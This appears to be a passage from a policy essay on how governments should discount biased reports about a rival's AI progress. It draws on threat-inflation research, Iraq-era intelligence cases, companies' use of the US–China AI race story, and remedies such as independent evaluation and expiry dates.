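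The brevity of the assessment's AI section is weak evidence about what the agencies believe, because the assessment deals mainly with the coming year and the agencies give policy-makers more information in classified settings. It does not prove that they see no emergency, or that they are complacent. Someone who thinks the assessment understates the threat could point to its foreword, which warns against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. CNAS makes a related complaint about policy in general, that attention to American models has left an "analytical vacuum" about Chinese ones.

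The cryptographic discoveries are a better example for the critics. In March the agencies described a future quantum computer as the threat to encryption, but by December two companies had used AI to find cryptographic weaknesses. The discoveries came from American laboratories, so a search for Chinese progress would not have found them.

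## Discounting reports from people with an interest in them

Many of the people who tell a government about a rival's AI stand to gain or lose from how the government responds. A company may want a subsidy, a chip maker may want to keep its foreign customers, and an official may have promised the president good news. The government still has to listen to them, because they often know things that nobody else does, but it can estimate how much to trust them.

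### Correcting a credence for bias

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to decisive AI. A careful adviser would say "close" 80 per cent of the time if the rival were close and 10 per cent if it were not. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises the odds from 5:95 to 40:95, a probability of about 30 per cent. A contractor who sells AI to the army would say "close" 90 per cent of the time if the rival were close and 60 per cent if it were not. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the probability to only about 7 per cent.

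The table adds a chip exporter who prefers to sound reassuring.

| Source | Says "close" if true | Says "close" if false | Credence after "close" | Credence after "not close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Contractor | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Chip exporter | 40% | 5% | 30% | 3.2% |

The contractor's warning is weak evidence of a threat, but it is not evidence against one. It would count against the threat only if he were more likely to say "close" when the rival was far behind than when it was close, which would be an unusual bias. Someone who becomes less worried after hearing a lobbyist's warning is therefore making a mistake. If the contractor says "not close", the government should believe him almost as much as it would believe the careful adviser, because he is speaking against his own interest. The exporter's alarm deserves attention for the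 same reason.

A government often doesn't know whether a source is biased. Suppose it thinks an adviser is equally likely to be careful or to say "close" regardless of the facts. She would say "close" 90 per cent of the time if the rival were close and 55 per cent if it were not. That ratio of about 1.6 would raise the government's credence to only 8 per cent. Serious doubt about a source can weaken its report nearly as much as proof of bias, which is a good reason to check sources' past statements before a crisis.

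Another mistake is to count repetitions of one claim as separate evidence. If ten sources like the contractor reached their conclusions independently, the government could multiply their ratios to get 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise its credence to 75 per cent. If all ten were repeating one consultant's briefing, they would count as a single report and the credence would stay at 7 per cent. An analyst therefore has to find out who first made a claim, and how that person knew, before counting how many people believe it.

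### Theories of threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of it. The claims may go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. They may assume the worst on several largely unrelated questions. The people making them may accept alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence. The reasoning may also be circular, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostility and his hostility from his weapons.

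The second sign is especially useful for AI, which raises four largely separate questions: whether China is trying to build AGI, how close it is, how decisive AGI would be, and what Beijing would do with it. An honest analyst could find all four answers alarming, or all four reassuring, but one who does so regardless of the evidence is probably not judging each question on its merits.

In theory, a democracy should correct exaggerated claims about threats, because voters suffer from a bad war and so have reason to listen to critics. Kaufmann calls this the marketplace of ideas. He blames its failure before the invasion of Iraq on the White House's control of intelligence, the public's trust in the president on foreign policy, and the fear that followed the September 2001 attacks. He also blames the weak response from the press, independent experts and the opposition. More than 130 members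 of Congress attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and by his account none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

Kaufmann's fifth explanation is that the administration changed the question. Until 2002 the debate was about whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Officials then began to ask whether Saddam would attack Americans directly. Most voters had no settled views on this, and few politicians wanted to defend a dictator's intentions. Kaufmann thinks the new question also lowered the standard of proof for the weapons claims, even though Saddam's intentions were not evidence of what weapons he had built. The debate about AI could change in the same way if officials stopped asking whether China would sell more AI than the United States and started asking whether China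 would rule the world.

Others disagree about why the claims succeeded. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), an exchange of letters with Kaufmann, and *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains their success. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer's 2009 collection on the politics of fear compares four kinds of theory, which emphasize different causes: the pressures states face from one another (the realist view), domestic politics, psychology, and shared ideas about what counts as a threat. If domestic politics is the main cause, a government should discount reports from people who stand to gain, but if psychology is, a retired professor with nothing to gain may be just as wrong as a contractor.

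*Alarums and Excursions*, a Cato Institute chapter, favours the political explanation and argues that people can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how unlikely it is. Someone could do the same by warning a beginner on a gentle ski slope about avalanches that killed experts on remote mountains. The chapter adds that military spending benefits a few organisations a lot and costs each taxpayer a little, so the organisations have far more reason to study the subject and argue about it. Think-tank analysts who hope for government jobs learn to write about how to meet a threat and to avoid asking whether it is serious.

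Cato is a libertarian institute that has long wanted a smaller American military role abroad, so its argument deserves a discount too. Cato expects agencies to exaggerate the threats that suit their existing work, but to neglect those that would require them to reorganise. An air force might overstate the danger from a rival's drones while ignoring a program that designs viruses. If so, a government that halved every official warning would underestimate the neglected threats even more.

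In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies mainly after they have publicly committed to a policy and face strong opposition at home. In 1969, for example, the Nixon administration was defending a controversial missile defence system. The CIA had written in a draft estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to seek the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but the agency's director deleted the passage after the Pentagon objected. If Rovner is right, an estimate of a rival's AI written before the president took a public position deserves more weight than one written afterwards.

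### Choosing which secrets to publish

Officials who control classified evidence can mislead the public just by choosing which parts to release. Shortly before Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002, the administration released part of the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to Kaufmann, it withheld forty caveats and dissents and did not declassify the dissents until July 2003. It also quoted Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995, as saying that Iraq had lied to inspectors. But it did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war.

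An agency can mislead the public by publishing only its alarming reports, even if every report is genuine. Suppose it has ten independent reports about a rival's AI, each with a 60 per cent chance of being alarming if the threat is real and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Four are alarming, which is the number to expect if there is no threat. A reader who starts with a credence of 5 per cent that the threat is real should lower it to about 2 per cent after seeing all ten reports. If the agency publishes only the four alarming ones and the reader takes them for the whole file, the reader will raise that credence to 21 per cent, about nine times too high.

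The public can't correct for this without knowing how many reports the agency withheld. Legislators could at least ask for that number, which would usually reveal nothing about spies or satellites.

Secrecy can mislead officials as well. In September 2002, the British defence intelligence analyst Brian Jones and his colleagues questioned the wording of the government's dossier on Iraq. Their superiors told them that another report, which they could not see, answered their doubts. British intelligence withdrew that report as unreliable in July 2003, and the Butler inquiry later found that experts in the field should have seen it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends Jones's memoir as a first-hand account of intelligence declining into propaganda.

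Kaufmann concludes that the exaggerations did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. Jervis's later study makes that hard to accept in full, because it found that the analysts were honestly overconfident. The two accounts can both be partly right, but they call for different corrections. Releasing the whole file would correct selective quotation, but it would not correct an assumption that every analyst had started from.

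### Technology companies and the race with China

*When the chips are down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. It compares what companies said about China in advertisements, hearings and policy papers with what they were asking for at the time. Before the paper came out, co-author Liu summarised it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

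Companies have cited competition with China to argue for very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, and the software company Palantir cited the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

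*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that the race with China has become a justification for loosening rules at home, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on the need to beat China. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately, because both were at the same hearing, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a witness.

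Officials and advisers have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who feared China would reach AGI first restricted its access to chips. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought the United States would win by selling its technology as widely as possible. An argument that supports both withholding chips and selling them is not a reason to choose one over the other.

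This is good evidence that the companies had a motive, since they gained from the story and used it whenever it helped them. It is not evidence that the story is false, because a company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do. Showing that the story is false requires evidence about China, such as the fact that Beijing has made no move to pool the country's computing power for an AGI project. Liu accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say.

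Transformer discloses interests of its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It has also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations whose staff helped shape the American chip controls, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. It is hard to say which way this funder would bias an article, because it has paid for work on both sides of the argument and Liu names it among the influences on the policy she criticises.

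The paper and the article count as one source. Liu wrote the article and co-wrote the paper, and Shakeel Hashim, another of the paper's authors, edits Transformer. The wider criticism of the race story also comes from fewer sources than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a very similar argument, that the race began as a fiction and that many of its promoters profit from it. Together, these works amount to one line of research and several people who were persuaded by it.

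A false story about a race can become true if the rival believes it. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American AI plan, which announces a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. A government that repeats an exaggerated claim may therefore push its rival to act in ways that provide better evidence for the claim a few years later.

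### The reported "AGI Manhattan Project"

The best-known example of a warning about China from someone who stood to gain from it became public in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Landymore's retelling in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things."

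One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. The first finding concerns Altman's motive, and only the second bears on whether China had a project. Landymore writes that the official thought Altman had "made it all up", but the official's quoted words do not establish this, because Altman might have been passing on a rumour he believed. China had published a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which a rumour could easily have exaggerated.

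The claim was still probably false. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide from agencies that were looking for it. Suppose Altman's warning had raised the probability an official gave the claim from 5 to 7 per cent, and a search had an 80 per cent chance of finding a real project. Finding nothing would lower that probability to less than 2 per cent. Altman's answer about his source also counted against the claim, because somebody who needed billions of dollars and had good evidence would almost certainly have shown it.

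All the press coverage of the claim goes back to The New Yorker, so reports in five newspapers still amount to one investigation. Some of the magazine's material on Altman's honesty also came from people with an interest in the matter. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the magazine drew on memos from Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI and founded companies that compete with it. But the account of what intelligence officials found does not depend on those memos.

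According to the same investigation, Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, suggested in 2017 that the company might play governments off against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then its policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The company dropped the idea after some employees threatened to resign. A government can't expect a supplier to calm its fear of a rival if the supplier hopes to sell to both.

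### People who gain from low estimates

Chip sellers have an interest in governments taking a calmer view of China. When the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers, Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The company calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. That may be correct, but Nvidia would make the same argument even if sharing did not help America.

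Consultants and executives with experience of China are in a similar position. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and investors who want light regulation and public money. He also discloses that he spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes many of the same points about the harm from chip controls, but its author has co-written work on this subject with Graylin, so the two essays are not independent.

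Graylin is more credible by Kaufmann's test because his answers are not all reassuring. He thinks Chinese models are only two or three months behind American ones, which sounds alarming, and uses this to argue that chip controls have failed. He is reassuring about what China wants and about whether any lead could be decisive.

Supporters of chip controls can have the opposite incentive, to understate a rival's progress. In May 2025 Clark, by then at Anthropic, said that people had exaggerated the abilities of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic was campaigning to keep chips from China, and a low estimate of DeepSeek's abilities suggested that the controls were working. Clark's statement could have helped that campaign, although it looks like one made against interest if we assume that an American laboratory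 wants to frighten Washington about China. To correct for bias, a government therefore needs to know what policy the speaker wants and which of the four claims would help to get it.

The rival state has interests of its own. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign to present China as a responsible leader in AI safety, including a vice-minister's speech at the United Nations and a video appearance by two Chinese experts at a Capitol Hill event. A government that feared sabotage or tighter chip controls would want to look cooperative, and so would one that sincerely wanted safety rules. These appearances are therefore weak evidence of China's intentions. A commitment that would hinder China if it were planning a sprint, such as letting foreigners inspect a large data centre, would be much better evidence.

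Officials may also want a low estimate to protect a policy. In 1967 President Johnson's government was telling Americans they were winning in Vietnam. CIA analysts thought the enemy might have half a million people or more under arms or in support, but the military command in Saigon would not accept a total above 300,000. The CIA's director gave way, and a few months later a large communist offensive surprised the American public. Rovner treats this as politicised intelligence, as he does later cases of exaggeration. An administration that had staked its reputation on an AI agreement with Beijing could put the same pressure on anyone who found signs of cheating.

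### When interested people know most

Discounting interested sources can mean losing good evidence, because the people who know most about AI usually work for companies that build it. A well-informed insider can be worth hearing despite a strong motive. Suppose an engineer at a leading laboratory would say "close" 99 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. His warning is 3.3 times as likely if it is true, so it raises a credence of 5 per cent to 15 per cent. An impartial professor with no access to recent models might say "close" 55 per cent of the time if it were true and 45 per cent if it were false. Her warning would raise the same credence to only 6 per cent.

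Todd found that company leaders forecast AI progress more accurately than the public and superforecasters did, even though the leaders had much more to gain. A government that had ignored the companies because they had products to sell would have had a less accurate picture of AI in 2026.

Their knowledge covers only part of the argument, however. The head of an AI company can judge how quickly models are improving, and perhaps how far a published Chinese model is behind, but has no special knowledge of what the Politburo has decided or how a future Chinese government would use its power. Altman's reported claim was about a secret foreign project, which the officials he was briefing should have known more about than he did. Those officials have blind spots too, but they may also have good evidence that they cannot publish. Graylin concedes this in the case of export controls, although he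 opposes most of them.

### Remedies

An independent technical evaluation lets a state judge a claim by the evidence instead of by its source. If a company says that a Chinese model can hack into power stations, a government laboratory can test the model, and the company's motives no longer matter much. This works best for models that anyone can download. It can't reveal what a foreign laboratory has kept secret or what a government intends. The evaluators also need protection from pressure by the companies whose cooperation they depend on and by ministers who want a particular answer.

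Competing teams of analysts can help, but officials can misuse them. When the regular agencies called Iraqi exiles unreliable, the Pentagon set up an office that, in Kaufmann's account, was willing to confirm the exiles' claims. Suppose three independent teams are each as good as the careful adviser, and an official publishes only the most alarming conclusion. The chance that at least one team says "close" is 99 per cent if the threat is real and 27 per cent if it is not. The ratio of these chances is less than 4, compared with 8 for a single team. The published conclusion would therefore raise a credence of 5 per cent to 16 per cent, while the same conclusion from one honest team would raise it to 30 per cent. Extra teams improve the evidence only if the government must publish all their conclusions, or at least show them to the legislature. Choosing members for their past accuracy would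 also avoid the main weakness of Team B, whose members were known for their opinions.

Publishing confidence levels makes it harder to present a guess as a fact. The Iraq estimate had such levels, but the public did not see the dissents beside them. In American courts, if one side reads out part of a document, the other can insist that the court also hear whatever else fairness requires. A similar rule for intelligence would oblige a government that quoted an estimate to release its main caveats too, or to let a cross-party committee summarise them.

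Readers can misunderstand an estimate even when it is published. In 2007 the US government released the main judgements of an estimate on Iran. The first, made with high confidence, was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Many readers missed a footnote explaining that "weapons programme" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb. A published estimate about AGI would need to define AGI in its first sentence.

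An expiry date limits the harm when all the other safeguards fail. Suppose trade controls do 2 units of harm a year for ten years and would prevent 30 units of loss if the threat were real. Without a review, the government should be at least 67 per cent confident before it imposes them. Now suppose the controls lapse each year unless the government proves its case again, and each review has an even chance of ending them if the threat is imaginary. A false alarm would then last two years on average, and the threshold would fall to 29 per cent, assuming that a review never ends controls that are needed. A credible expiry date can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence, so it should appeal to people who are worried about the threat.

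The review has to be more than a formality. An American law of 1976 ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Expiry dates work better when someone else has to agree to an extension. Several surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree to extend them. For AI, the law could require a fresh vote and an estimate from analysts who had no part in the original decision before chip controls, secrecy orders or the budget of a crash programme are renewed. A later review can't undo an air raid, so the evidence for one has to be good enough when it is launched.
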